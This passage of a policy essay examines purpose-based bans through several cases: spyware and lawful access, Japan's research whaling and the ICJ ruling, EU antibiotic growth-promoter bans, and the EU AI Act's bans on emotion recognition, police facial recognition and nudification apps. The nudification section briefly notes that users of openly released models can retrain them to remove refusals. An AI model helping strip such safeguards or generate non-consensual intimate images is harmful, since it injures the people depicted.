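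These provisions have applied since 8 August 2025, two months after Citizen Lab published its findings, so they came too late to protect Pellegrino. They might not have protected Casarini and Caccia, who were activists, unless either had a link to a journalist of the kind the provisions cover. The EU treaties also leave national security to member states, and governments may argue that this puts their intelligence services outside Article 4. But Article 4 addresses the abuse in Italy more directly than the American rules do, because it forbids targeting certain people and requires someone outside the agency to approve any exception.

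### Lawful access or a full ban

Investigators want spyware mainly because of encryption. When a trafficker uses Signal, an order to the phone company produces scrambled data, and the app's operator cannot read the messages either. Lyons gave this reason in his letter, and DHS told NPR that its technologies help catch murderers, drug dealers and people who abuse children. When the United States blacklisted NSO, the company similarly said that its work prevents terrorism and crime, according to OCCRP's *U.S. Blacklists Pegasus Spyware Producer* (2021). Supporters of police hacking also argue that breaking into one suspect's phone is better than forcing every app to build in a way around its encryption. This last argument is strong because a built-in weakness would affect everyone who used the app.

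It is much harder to say how often spyware solves a case that other methods could not. According to two Democrats in Congress, Ron Wyden and Greg Casar, federal police have used hacking tools for more than 25 years, but the government publishes annual reports only on wiretaps, not on these tools. In August 2026 they asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to review the subject (Starks, 2026, *Lawmakers seek watchdog review of federal hacking of Americans*). Without published figures, the case for lawful access depends on the seriousness of the crimes that officials mention and on trust that spyware is necessary to solve them.

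Supporters of a full ban argue that even careful use of spyware does harm. Spyware works only while the phone has a flaw that the manufacturer does not know about or has not fixed, and every phone of the same model has that flaw. Access Now argues that by buying these tools the United States feeds a market in such flaws, which other governments and criminals can also exploit. Maria Villegas Bravo, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, calls this a grave risk to national security. On this view, a warrant cannot make the purchase safe, because it protects only the suspect and not the other people put at risk.

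The other main argument is that permitted buyers can misuse spyware. Italy used Graphite on activists, and victims can rarely tell who is responsible, let alone whether a court approved. Function creep is also a risk, because an agency that owns spyware for fentanyl cases will find it useful in other cases.

However, few of the American critics ask for a total ban. Access Now wants DHS to halt its spyware contracts until the department's inspector general checks them, and wants Congress to write a stronger version of the executive order into law. The Knight Institute wants limits on when the government may use spyware. Quintin told NPR that using spyware should require the strictest judicial oversight and be proportionate to the crime.

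A ban on commercial spyware alone would also leave government-built tools in place, and those can leak. In 2026 a court sentenced a former senior official of the defence contractor L3Harris for stealing and selling hacking tools developed for the federal government. To prevent such leaks, a ban would have to cover the government's own tools and the firms that make them, while letting security researchers find and test flaws so that manufacturers can fix them. It would need an exemption much like section 2(l), and somebody would have to check that the people using it were doing research.

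## Research whaling and farm antibiotics as claimed exceptions

The 1946 whaling treaty exempts hunting for scientific research, and for decades each government decided for itself whether the hunts it permitted were research. Japan killed thousands of whales under this exemption after the treaty's members banned commercial whaling. Similarly, in 2006 the EU banned the use of antibiotics to speed up farm animals' growth but still let vets prescribe them for disease. In both cases, critics suspected that the banned activity went on under the permitted name. Official bodies counted the whales and the drugs before and after each ban, so it is possible to estimate how much of it continued.

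### Whaling under research permits

The treaty's catch limits are in a Schedule, which members amend through the International Whaling Commission (IWC). In 1982 they set the commercial catch limit at zero, starting with the 1985/86 Antarctic season. An amendment does not bind a member that objects in time. Japan objected, but withdrew its objection in 1986 after the United States threatened to shut Japanese boats out of American fishing grounds, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*.

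Article VIII lets any member government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers and on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". The rest of the treaty does not apply to these hunts, and the hunters may sell the meat. The government must report its permits, and the IWC's Scientific Committee comments on each proposal in advance but cannot refuse it.

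Japan's first Antarctic research programme, JARPA, began in 1987/88, as soon as hunting under the objection ended. The International Whaling Commission's *Total Catches* gives these figures for the Antarctic:

| Seasons | Japan's legal basis | Whales killed per season |
|---|---|---|
| 1985/86 and 1986/87 | Objection to the ban | 1,941 |
| 1987/88 to 1994/95 | Research permits (JARPA) | 241 to 330 |
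| 1995/96 to 2004/05 | Research permits (JARPA) | 389 to 452 |
| 2005/06 to 2009/10 | Research permits (JARPA II) | 508 to 866 |
| 2010/11 to 2013/14 | Research permits (JARPA II) | 103 to 267 |
| 2014/15 | None, after a court ruling | 0 |
| 2015/16 to 2018/19 | New research permits | 333 to 335 |

The ban on commercial whaling clearly reduced Japan's catch. Japan took 2,769 whales, including those from its coastal hunt, in 1986 and the Antarctic summer that followed. Two years later it took 241, all under research permits. The research catch then grew because Japan enlarged its Antarctic programme and added others in the North Pacific and along its own coast. In 2005 and the following Antarctic summer it reached 1,243, about 45 percent of the 1986 figure.

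Japan caught far more whales under research permits after the moratorium on commercial whaling than before it. WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*, a campaign group's briefing, puts the catch at 840 in the 31 years before the moratorium, or about 27 a year. From 1987 to 2019 the total was 17,637, or roughly 550 a year. This twentyfold increase makes it likely that commercial whaling was relabelled as research, but does not prove it. While commercial whaling was legal, biologists could presumably take samples from whales that the industry had already killed, so they had little need for permits. Some of the increase may also reflect JARPA's stated aim of estimating whale numbers to settle disagreements over the moratorium.

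Iceland did much the same on a smaller scale. It had not objected to the ban, and it killed an average of 90 whales a year under research permits from 1986 to 1989. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) reports that Iceland exported most of the products to Japan, although the IWC had resolved that they should go mainly to local consumers.

### How the Court tested the purpose

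Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice in May 2010 over JARPA II, a programme under which Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Japan replied that the hunt was research and that Article VIII therefore exempted it.

The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) held that a government's own view of its purpose could not settle the matter. The Court asked two questions:

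1. Does the programme involve scientific research?
2. If it kills whales, are its design and implementation reasonable in relation to its stated objectives?

The Court compared Japan's stated objectives with the number of whales Japan planned to kill, how it chose that number, how many it actually killed, the timetable, the published results and the cooperation with other researchers. It declined to rank the objectives by scientific merit or to ask what individual officials privately wanted. It also did not define scientific research. Australia had proposed a four-part definition that included peer review, but the Court rejected it as a description of good research rather than an interpretation of the treaty.

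JARPA II passed the first part of the test, since its activities could "broadly be characterized" as scientific research. The Court also accepted that researchers could not get some of the data without killing whales. The programme failed the second part, mostly because of its numbers:

- The target for minke whales was about double that of JARPA's last years, although the two programmes had largely the same objectives.
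- By Japan's own calculations, the samples of fin whales and humpbacks were too small to produce the information it wanted.
- Japan had no studies of whether it could kill fewer whales and rely more on methods such as biopsies and satellite tags.
- In seven seasons it killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, and it reached its minke target only once. It never revised the objectives or the targets.

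Japan defended the shortfall by arguing that a much smaller catch could still give meaningful results. This weakened its case, because it implied that the target of 850 was larger than the research required. After catching about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the programme's objectives.

Selling the meat did not by itself disqualify the programme. But the Court said a government may not fund its research by killing more whales than the research reasonably requires, and it found evidence that funding had influenced JARPA II's design. It also held that all whaling falls under the bans unless it is for research or aboriginal subsistence, so Japan could not avoid the bans by creating a third exempt category.

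On 31 March 2014 the Court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside Article VIII, and it ordered Japan to revoke them. It also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met the treaty's requirements for submitting its proposal to the Scientific Committee. The duty to consult experts had done little to restrain the programme, because Japan could comply with it and still issue the permits.

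The Court could compare a written plan with the results, so it did not need to know the owner's intentions, as an inspector faced with a crate of tear gas grenades would. According to *The ICJ Whaling Case*, some scientists praised this approach in the journal *Science* as a model for separating scientific questions from other agendas.

### Japan's response

Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in 2014/15. It then issued new permits and took 333 to 335 minke whales in each of the next four seasons. This was about a third of JARPA II's target but more than Japan had caught in any of the four seasons before the ruling. The judgment had stopped JARPA II but left Japan free to design another programme. The Court had declined to order Japan to issue permits only for research, because the treaty already required that and the judges expected Japan to take account of their reasoning.

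The ruling also did not cover the North Pacific hunt, as Payne (2014) pointed out in *Australia v. Japan*. Japan's research catch there and along its coast fell from 224 whales in 2013 to 153 in 2016, then rose to 306 in 2018.

In 2019 Japan left the IWC and authorised commercial whaling in its own waters, according to Hakai Magazine. The IWC's figures show that Japan caught no whales for research and none in the Antarctic from 2020 to 2022. Its commercial catch in those years was 270 to 307 whales a year, less than half the total it took under permits in 2018 and the following Antarctic summer.

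The end of the research catch is probably the best evidence that Japan had relabelled commercial whaling as research. If Japan had mainly wanted data on Antarctic minke whales, it would still have needed them after 2019. But leaving the treaty also made an Antarctic hunt harder to defend diplomatically, and scientists can again take samples from the commercial catch. The timing shows that research whaling depended on the ban, but not that the research was a sham, and the Court never said it was.

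### Antibiotics to make animals grow

Farmers used to add small amounts of antibiotics to feed because the drugs made animals grow faster. The practice also favors resistant bacteria, which can spread from farms to people. The EU withdrew some of these growth promoters first, then banned the rest from 1 January 2006. Vets could still prescribe antibiotics for treatment, so a farmer who wanted a growth promoter might obtain a similar drug on prescription.

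#### The Netherlands

Bondt, Puister and colleagues (2012), in *Trends in veterinary antibiotic use in the Netherlands 2004-2012*, give these national sales in tonnes of active ingredient:

| Year | Treatment | Growth promotion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 310 | 250 | 560 |
| 2000 | 356 | 205 | 561 |
| 2001 | 376 | 180 | 556 |
| 2002 | 390 | 140 | 530 |
| 2003 | 378 | 120 | 498 |
| 2004 | 434 | 80 | 514 |
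| 2005 | 487 | 40 | 527 |
| 2006 | 519 | 0 | 519 |
| 2007 | 565 | 0 | 565 |
| 2008 | 506 | 0 | 506 |
| 2009 | 495 | 0 | 495 |
| 2010 | 433 | 0 | 433 |
| 2011 | 338 | 0 | 338 |
| 2012 (estimate) | 244 | 0 | 244 |

Between 1999 and 2007, antibiotic growth promoters fell by 250 tonnes and antibiotics sold for treatment rose by 255 tonnes, which offset the entire decline, at least by weight. Livestock numbers do not explain the increase, because sales for treatment per kilogram of live animal doubled over the same years.

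The official Dutch monitoring report, VANTURES's *MARAN-2007*, attributes only part of the increase to substitution. It lists several other possible causes. Farms were getting bigger, and larger sow farms used more antibiotics. Feed had become harder to digest because ingredients were expensive and the law no longer allowed animal protein in it. New drugs had also come on the market.

The same report gives antibiotic use on a sample of farms, which allows a rough check for substitution. Chickens and pigs were the main animals that received growth promoters, at least in neighbouring Denmark, so substitution should have raised use in those animals but not in dairy cows. From 2004 to 2007, use rose from 19 to 33 daily doses a year for the average broiler chicken and from 13 to 16 for the average fattening pig, while use in dairy cows fell slightly. These changes fit substitution, but a slight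 fall on farms with sows and piglets does not. The broiler figure for 2007 comes from only 29 farms, and bigger farms or worse feed could have produced much the same pattern.

Britain was under the same EU ban, but its sales of antibiotics for animals fell from 446 tonnes in 2005 to 384 in 2008, according to 3tres3's *United Kingdom*, before rising to 447 in 2010. So banning antibiotics for growth promotion does not automatically increase their use for treatment.

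#### Denmark

Danish farmers gave up growth promoters earlier and mostly voluntarily. The figures below, again in tonnes, come from DANMAP (2000), the country's monitoring programme, except the 2000 and 2001 treatment figures, which come from the magazine Choices (2003).

| Year | Treatment | Growth promotion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 53.4 | 79.3 | 132.7 |
| 1992 | 73.2 | 99.7 | 172.9 |
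| 1994 | 89.9 | 115.8 | 205.7 |
| 1996 | 48.0 | 105.5 | 153.5 |
| 1998 | 57.3 | 49.3 | 106.6 |
| 1999 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 74.2 |
| 2000 | 80.6 | 0 | 80.6 |
| 2001 | 94.2 | 0 | 94.2 |

From 1996 to 2001, Danish use of antibiotics as growth promoters fell by 105.5 tonnes, while their use for treatment rose by 46.2 tonnes, offsetting a little under half of the fall. By this measure, the Danish withdrawal worked much better than the Dutch one.

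Denmark also withdrew growth promoters in two stages, which helps identify the cause of the rise. Farmers stopped giving them to poultry, cattle and pigs over 35 kilograms in early 1998. Antibiotic use for treatment fell slightly, from 28 milligrams per kilogram of meat in 1997 to just under 27 in 1998. Farmers stopped giving growth promoters to piglets in the second half of 1999, and oral tetracycline use rose by 4 tonnes, or 40 percent, that year. The industry said piglets were getting diarrhoea after weaning.

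If the industry was right, the growth promoters had been suppressing a disease, and much of this increase came from vets legally treating that disease when it returned, not from relabelling. DANMAP concluded that some herds could not manage without a more or less constant supply of antibiotics. Sales figures do not show whether a vet was treating sick piglets or prescribing a growth promoter under another name.

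Grave, Jensen and colleagues (2006) found that the growth in treatment was mainly in weaning pigs and correlated with the number of pigs produced. But the number of pigs slaughtered rose by only about 10 percent between 1996 and 1999, while treatment rose by 29 percent, so higher pig production can explain only part of the increase.

One likely reason treatment filled less of the gap in Denmark is that vets earned less from prescribing antibiotics the animals did not need. *Restrictions on antimicrobial use in food animal production* explains that in 1995 the government capped the profit vets could make from selling antibiotics. Recorded treatment almost halved between 1994 and 1996, but some of this fall may be due to a change in data source, since the figures up to 1994 come from the pig industry and the later ones from the Danish Medicines Agency.

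The Danish advantage shrank over time. Antibiotic use per pig rose by 39 percent between 2001 and 2010, according to 3tres3's *Denmark* (2011). PoultryMed's *DANMAP 2011* (2012) reports that total use fell by 15 percent to 107.9 tonnes in 2011, which implies about 127 tonnes in 2010. The 2010 total was more than four-fifths of the amount used in 1996, when growth promoters were still legal.

Tonnage is also an imperfect measure of the harm. Danish farmers used 68 tonnes of tylosin, a growth promoter in the macrolide family of drugs, in 1996. In 2001 they used about 14 tonnes of macrolides and related drugs for treatment and none for growth, so animals' exposure to these drugs fell sharply even though their use for treatment had nearly doubled. WHO (2003) nevertheless reported signs that the additional treatment might be increasing resistance in one kind of gut bacterium.

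A ban on a single drug left farmers free to use others. Denmark banned the growth promoter avoparcin in 1995, and its use fell from 24 tonnes in 1994 to zero in 1996. Over the same two years, the use of tylosin for growth promotion rose by 31 tonnes.

### What limits on quantity achieved

The Dutch livestock industries signed an agreement in 2008 to use antibiotics responsibly. The government then set a target of halving total use between 2009 and 2013. Bondt and colleagues estimated from sales in the first half of 2012 that the country would reach the target a year early, with a fall of 51 percent. Farmers were using 244 tonnes for treatment, less than in 1999, when they had also used 250 tonnes of growth promoters.

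The target explains at most part of the decline, because sales had already fallen by 12 percent between 2007 and 2009 and the industries had begun to record antibiotic use on every farm. The SDa, a Dutch medicines authority, later compared individual farms and vets with one another. Its *Usage of antibiotics in agricultural livestock in the Netherlands in 2016* (2017) reported further reductions for 2016, including 30 percent in broilers. *A Review of the Effectiveness of Current US Policies on Antimicrobial Use* found the same combination of strict rules, reduction targets and close tracking in every country whose approach it examined. Nobody has tested a target without tracking, and it is hard to see how one could work.

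A target in tonnes can also mislead, because drugs differ in strength. In an example from Bondt and colleagues, 800 grams of one active ingredient is a day's treatment for 80,000 kilograms of pig, while 5 kilograms of another treats only 100,000 kilograms. Farmers could have met the target by switching to stronger drugs instead of treating fewer animals. They do not seem to have done so, since the number of daily doses also fell in all five kinds of farming in the study.

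Denmark applied its limits to individual farms. Under the Yellow Card scheme of 2010, a pig farm that used more than about twice the average amount of antibiotics had to have a vet draw up a plan to reduce its use. If that failed, officials could inspect the farm without notice, at the farmer's expense, and restrict repeat prescriptions. EMA and EFSA, the EU's agencies for medicines and food safety, report that antibiotic use per pig fell by 25 percent between 2009 and 2011, exceeding the scheme's target of a 10 percent cut by 2013.

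*Close to a Decade of Decrease in Antimicrobial Usage* found that the sow herds that had used the most antimicrobials were at first the most likely to reduce their use. This would be expected if the limits worked, but unusually high users also tend to move back towards the average without intervention. EMA and EFSA add that the reduction had no effect on how often pigs developed chronic pleuritis, an inflammation of the lining of the lungs. This suggests that some of the earlier treatment had been unnecessary, even though vets had prescribed it.

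Antibiotic use in Danish animals has stayed at the lower level. They received 87.46 tonnes in 2024, according to the DTU National Food Institute's *DANMAP 2024 shows low resistance in Danish chicken meat* (2025). But piglets still get diarrhoea, and antibiotic use in piglets rose again after the EU banned medicinal zinc, another treatment for it, according to the institute's *EU ban on medicinal zinc for animals* (2023).

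### Checking the purpose or capping the amount

Relabelling is most tempting when the permitted activity produces the same thing as the forbidden one. Research whaling produces meat that can be sold, and a prescribed antibiotic may have some of the same effect as a growth promoter. These cases suggest that in such situations a ban based on purpose needs either an outside test of the purpose or a limit on the total quantity. The ban on expanding bullets seems to have needed neither, probably because armies had little use for them.

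Review by an outside body, such as a court, suits a small number of large programmes with written plans, but no court could examine every prescription on thousands of pig farms. Review is also slow. Australia's case against Japan's whaling took almost four years, and the hunt continued throughout. The losing side can also learn from the ruling how to write a better plan.

A limit on quantity works without proof of motive. If Article VIII had capped research catches at 50 whales a year, there would have been much less to argue about. But a cap can also block genuine uses, such as a study that needs a larger sample or treatment for a real outbreak on a farm. Someone also has to count, and the chemical weapons treaty limits the "types and quantities" of tear gas without requiring anyone to declare the amounts. The medical and safety exceptions in the EU's AI Act will likewise depend on whether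 someone can check the purpose or the amount of use.

The Danish scheme combined the two remedies without much work. Officials chose which farms to examine based on the quantity of drugs they used, and only those farms had to explain why their animals needed so many.

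## AI bans tied to a place or purpose of use

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by use. Article 5 bans the uses that lawmakers considered unacceptable. Other sensitive uses are "high-risk", which means they are lawful but carry duties such as risk management and human oversight. Most remaining uses face few rules or none. The same software can therefore be illegal in an office, high-risk in a shop and exempt when an army uses it.

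Article 5 originally listed eight practices, all of them illegal since 2 February 2025:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty, with the same likely result
- scoring people on their behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated or disproportionate ways
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone
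- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education
- inferring race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from a person's body
- live facial recognition by police in public places

### Practices and models

Almost all of these bans prohibit placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that "placing on the market" covers any commercial supply in the EU, including free online access, and that "putting into service" covers tools an organisation builds for itself. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

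Unlike the mine ban treaty, Article 5 does not forbid development, production or stockpiling. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale. A firm may therefore train a model that detects anger in voices, keep it, and sell it to shops. The ban on live facial recognition is narrower still, because it covers only use. Police may install facial recognition cameras all over a city, as long as they do not switch on the forbidden function.

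The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which supplies a system, and the deployer, which uses it. An employer that uses emotion-reading software on its staff breaks the law even if the supplier's contract forbade that use. The European Commission expects providers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, but accepts that a provider often cannot know whether a customer is using an emotion-reading tool in a workplace. Such a provider can mostly rely on its terms of use and instructions, but must act if it learns of misuse. It should not monitor its customers generally. A ban tied to a place therefore depends mostly on the deployer, which knows where the system is running.

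The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the larger figure once turnover passes €500 million. Each member state decides whether to fine its own public authorities, so a police force that breaks the ban may face no fine in some countries.

### What the military exclusion removes

The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the European Commission, the exclusion depends on the purpose, not on who uses the system, so a private contractor working for an intelligence agency also qualifies. None of the bans in Article 5 apply to these systems. An intelligence agency may run live facial recognition in a city square without breaking the Act, and an army may presumably read its recruits' emotions to decide whom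 to send into combat. Any limits on such uses have to come from other law or from suppliers' contracts.

The Act restricts the police and exempts the military, which is the reverse of the tear gas rule. The main reason is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the exemption is weak evidence about whether lawmakers thought military emotion recognition was harmless.

A system loses the exclusion when somebody uses it for another purpose, even temporarily. If an army lends its facial recognition system to the police to look for a suspect, the Act applies to that search. A company that sells one product to both police and intelligence services must make it comply with the Act, although the intelligence services' use stays exempt.

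Terrorism makes the boundary between national security and law enforcement hard to apply. The Court of Justice counts preventing terrorism as national security, while the Act treats police work against terrorism as law enforcement. A security service and the police could run the same search for the same suspect, and only the police would need authorisation under the Act. The Court has held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but someone would have to find out about a secret search to challenge it.

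### The emotion ban, element by element

**Inferring an emotion.** Software infers an emotion if it concludes that a person is happy, but not if it only notes that the person is smiling, so a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile. Pain and fatigue are physical states, so the ban also doesn't cover an alarm that detects a tired lorry driver. The European Commission adds that a vendor cannot avoid the ban by saying its product detects an angry "attitude".

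**Biometric data** is data that comes from a person's body or behaviour, such as facial expressions, voice, heartbeat or typing rhythm. It does not include the meaning of a person's words. The Commission limits the ban to systems that use biometric data, although the ban does not mention it. The Commission takes this limit from the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system", so that the ban and the high-risk rules cover the same technology.

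**Intentions.** The same definition covers systems that infer "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. The difference would matter for a warehouse camera that predicts from body language that a worker is about to steal, without judging the worker's mood. The Commission interprets the ban as covering intentions too, which would make the camera illegal. However, it also says that the bans should be read narrowly because they carry the highest fines, and a vendor could cite that against the Commission's interpretation. Employers might not benefit if a court refused to use the definition at all, because the definition also limits the ban to systems that use biometric data. Without that limit, the ban could extend to software that infers emotions from written messages.

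Under the ban, a workplace can be an office, a shop floor, a car or a video call. The ban protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Education includes universities, vocational schools and admissions tests. A person may choose to use a language app that reads emotions, but a school may not require its students to use it. Online exam software may track students' eyes to detect cheating, as long as it does not also judge whether they are anxious.

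The European Commission interprets the medical and safety exceptions for emotion recognition strictly. Therapeutic use requires a certified medical device. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not count. An employer may not monitor general stress levels or look for burnout and depression. It may detect dangerous stress in someone handling hazardous chemicals, but may not then use the data to judge that person's work. It may also use emotion recognition to help an autistic employee understand colleagues.

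Employers could use these exceptions to relabel a management tool as a safety device, since a stress monitor can be either. The Commission asks employers to limit how long they use such a system and on how many people, and suggests they get a written expert opinion beforehand as a check on its purpose. But the guidelines give no figures for these limits and do not require employers to send the opinion to anyone.

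### One call centre, three uses

Suppose a call centre buys software that listens to conversations and displays a score for anger.

If the software scores only the callers, the ban does not apply. The European Commission gives nearly the same example and mentions helping staff cope with angry customers. The system is high-risk, and the call centre must tell callers that it is operating. If the company used the scores to push distressed callers into ruinous contracts, it could break the separate bans on manipulation and exploitation.

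The company then starts scoring its agents' voices so that supervisors can see who sounds irritated, which is illegal. The Commission allows such scoring if the scores are used only to train the agent, never reach the personnel department and do not affect the agent's job. The Act contains no such exception for training, so a court might reject the Commission's reading. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a manager who has seen the scores cannot easily forget them when deciding on a promotion.

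Finally, the company moves to written chat, and the software judges agents' moods from their words. The emotion ban doesn't cover this because words are not biometric data, although the effect on the agent may be much the same. The software may still be high-risk under the Act's employment rules if the company uses it to evaluate staff. If it judged mood from typing rhythm instead, the ban would apply again.

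| What the software does | Position under the AI Act, on the Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| Scores callers' anger from their voices | High-risk, lawful |
| Scores agents' anger for supervisors | Banned |
| Scores agents' anger for their own training only | High-risk, lawful |
| Detects that an agent is tired | Outside the emotion rules |
| Judges agents' moods from their written words | Outside the emotion rules; may be high-risk as a tool for evaluating staff |
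| Judges agents' moods from their typing rhythm | Banned |
| Judges customers' moods from their typing rhythm | High-risk, lawful |

The software processes both sides of a call, so the lawful and banned versions may differ by only one setting. Any call centre that buys the product to use on its callers can also score its agents, which makes it easy for the lawful use to spread into the banned one.

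The duties on high-risk systems were due to limit the lawful uses from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this kind of system because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before that date may generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that important safeguards will take longer to apply. For now, a call centre that scores its callers mainly has to inform them and obey data protection law.

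### Why workplaces and schools

The Act gives two reasons for banning emotion recognition in these settings. The science is doubtful, since people express feelings differently across cultures and situations, and employers and schools have power over workers and students. Unlike a shopper, who can avoid the cameras by going elsewhere, an employee who refuses to be scored may lose a job. A wrong score also does more damage when the person reading it decides on pay or grades.

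Critics reply that the first reason applies everywhere. If software cannot reliably tell that a cashier is angry, it cannot reliably tell that a customer is about to commit a robbery, yet the European Commission says a supermarket may use it for that purpose with sufficient safeguards. The EU's data protection authorities took this view in a 2021 joint opinion that called for a general ban on emotion recognition, with narrow exceptions such as health and research. Differences in power do not explain the boundary well either, because a suspect in a police interview or an asylum seeker at a border has less freedom to walk away than most employees. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to extend the ban to police and border guards, but the final Act does not cover them.

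The critics are right about the science, and the exemption for government employers in the American polygraph law has the same weakness. The better defence of the boundary is practical, since an outsider can usually tell whether a person is at work or at school, and a general ban would have needed exceptions for medicine, research and help for disabled people. That supports starting with workplaces and schools, but it does not explain why the police should be exempt, since an outsider can recognise a police station just as easily. Member states may give workers more protection than the Act does, for example by removing the medical exception at work.

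### Live facial recognition by police

The ban on facial recognition applies only to "real-time" remote identification in publicly accessible places for law enforcement. "Remote" means that people take no active part, so the ban does not cover a passport gate where travellers present their faces. The ban also includes other ways of identifying people at a distance, such as by their walk.

Police may use live recognition when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

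1. finding missing people or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
2. preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
3. finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes the Act lists, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

Police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law permitting such searches, and a state may allow all three kinds, some of them or none. A court or independent authority must approve each use, normally in advance, and the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights. The European Commission gives the example of police searching a neighbourhood for a burglar whom witnesses have described. That search is illegal even though it has a single target and lasts only a weekend, because burglary is not on the list.

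This ban covers private companies only when they act for the police. A shopping centre that uses live facial recognition to look for shoplifters does not break Article 5 unless the police have given it the task. Other laws may still prohibit this use. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, warned a supermarket that it could not use live facial recognition against shoplifters.

The Act is much more lenient about searches that police run later on recorded footage. Identifying visitors as they enter a concert is a live search and falls under the ban. Police may instead film the visitors and run the software after an incident, which the Act classes as high-risk but allows. A short delay does not avoid the ban, and the Commission suggests that a delay becomes significant once the person has probably left the place.

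One of the Commission's own examples shows the effect most clearly. Somebody organises a street protest without notifying the city, an offence with a maximum sentence of six months. Police may not use live facial recognition to search for the organiser, but the AI Act lets them compare faces in the recordings with photographs on social media afterwards. Both searches involve the same person and cameras, and perhaps the same software.

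The official reason for distinguishing live from later searches is that live searches leave little time to correct mistakes and make people feel constantly watched. The first concern is sound, since officers may stop the wrong person within minutes. The second applies almost equally to recordings, because a protester who expects the footage to be searched next week may also stay at home. In *Glukhin v Russia*, the case behind the example, the European Court of Human Rights found both live and later facial recognition disproportionate against a peaceful protester. Human rights law may therefore forbid searches that the AI Act allows. The Act adds safeguards for later searches, but the 2026 amendment postponed them, along with other high-risk duties, to December 2027.

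### The "nudification" ban

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that early in 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not mention nudification. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces the EU's ban on these apps to the negotiating positions that the Council and Parliament took in March. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

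The ban covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Under the text adopted by the European Parliament and Council, a provider may not supply a system in either of two situations:

1. Generating such material is the system's intended purpose.
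2. The system's design or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

The ban therefore covers what users can foreseeably make a system do. A company that sells a general image generator with no filter cannot defend itself by pointing to terms of use that forbid nudes. The emotion ban is more lenient towards general-purpose providers, which can largely rely on their terms until they learn of misuse. One justification for the difference is that a filter can often recognise a nude image, whereas an anger score doesn't show whether the person scored is a caller or a call-centre agent.

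In *AI Act*, a June 2026 statement from the European Parliament, the Irish MEP Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through Parliament, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". That description is fair for apps made to undress people without their consent, but the law does not ban the underlying capability. Under its preamble, providers may still develop the technical means to generate images. A model that can produce nudes remains lawful if its safeguards are good enough, and so does an app that reliably obtains the consent of the person shown. Medical imaging and cartoonish pictures are also outside the ban.

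A model permitted to make nudes of consenting adults can still be used to make forbidden ones of people who have not consented. The safeguards are supposed to prevent this, and the preamble lists options such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. The criteria for judging them are the current state of the art and whether they demonstrably work, including against foreseeable attempts to get round them.

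Openly released models will be the difficult case. A user who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its refusals, and the provider would argue that it is not responsible for such a "significant technical modification". The preamble says that corrective measures should take account of how a provider released its system, which partly supports this argument. The argument is weaker if a widely available tool can remove the safeguards in a few minutes. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

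For users, the ban depends only on purpose. A user who deliberately makes a forbidden image breaks it, even by bypassing the safeguards of a lawful tool, but one who gets such an image by accident does not. The Act also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal activities, unless the activity is a crime. Someone who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a neighbour's photograph may therefore fall outside the Act in a country where making the image is not an offence. The duties on providers matter more as a result, because they apply whoever the user is.

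### Illinois and AI therapy

An Illinois law restricts AI in a profession rather than a place. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, adopted in August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

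The law defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health, but it exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A general chatbot whose maker never presents it as a therapist is therefore probably lawful, even if a user discusses depression with it every night. A regulator could argue that a chatbot that leads someone through a course of treatment is providing therapy, even if its maker does not call it that. But the law has no equivalent of the EU's clause on foreseeable outcomes, and it does not require makers of general chatbots to build safeguards.

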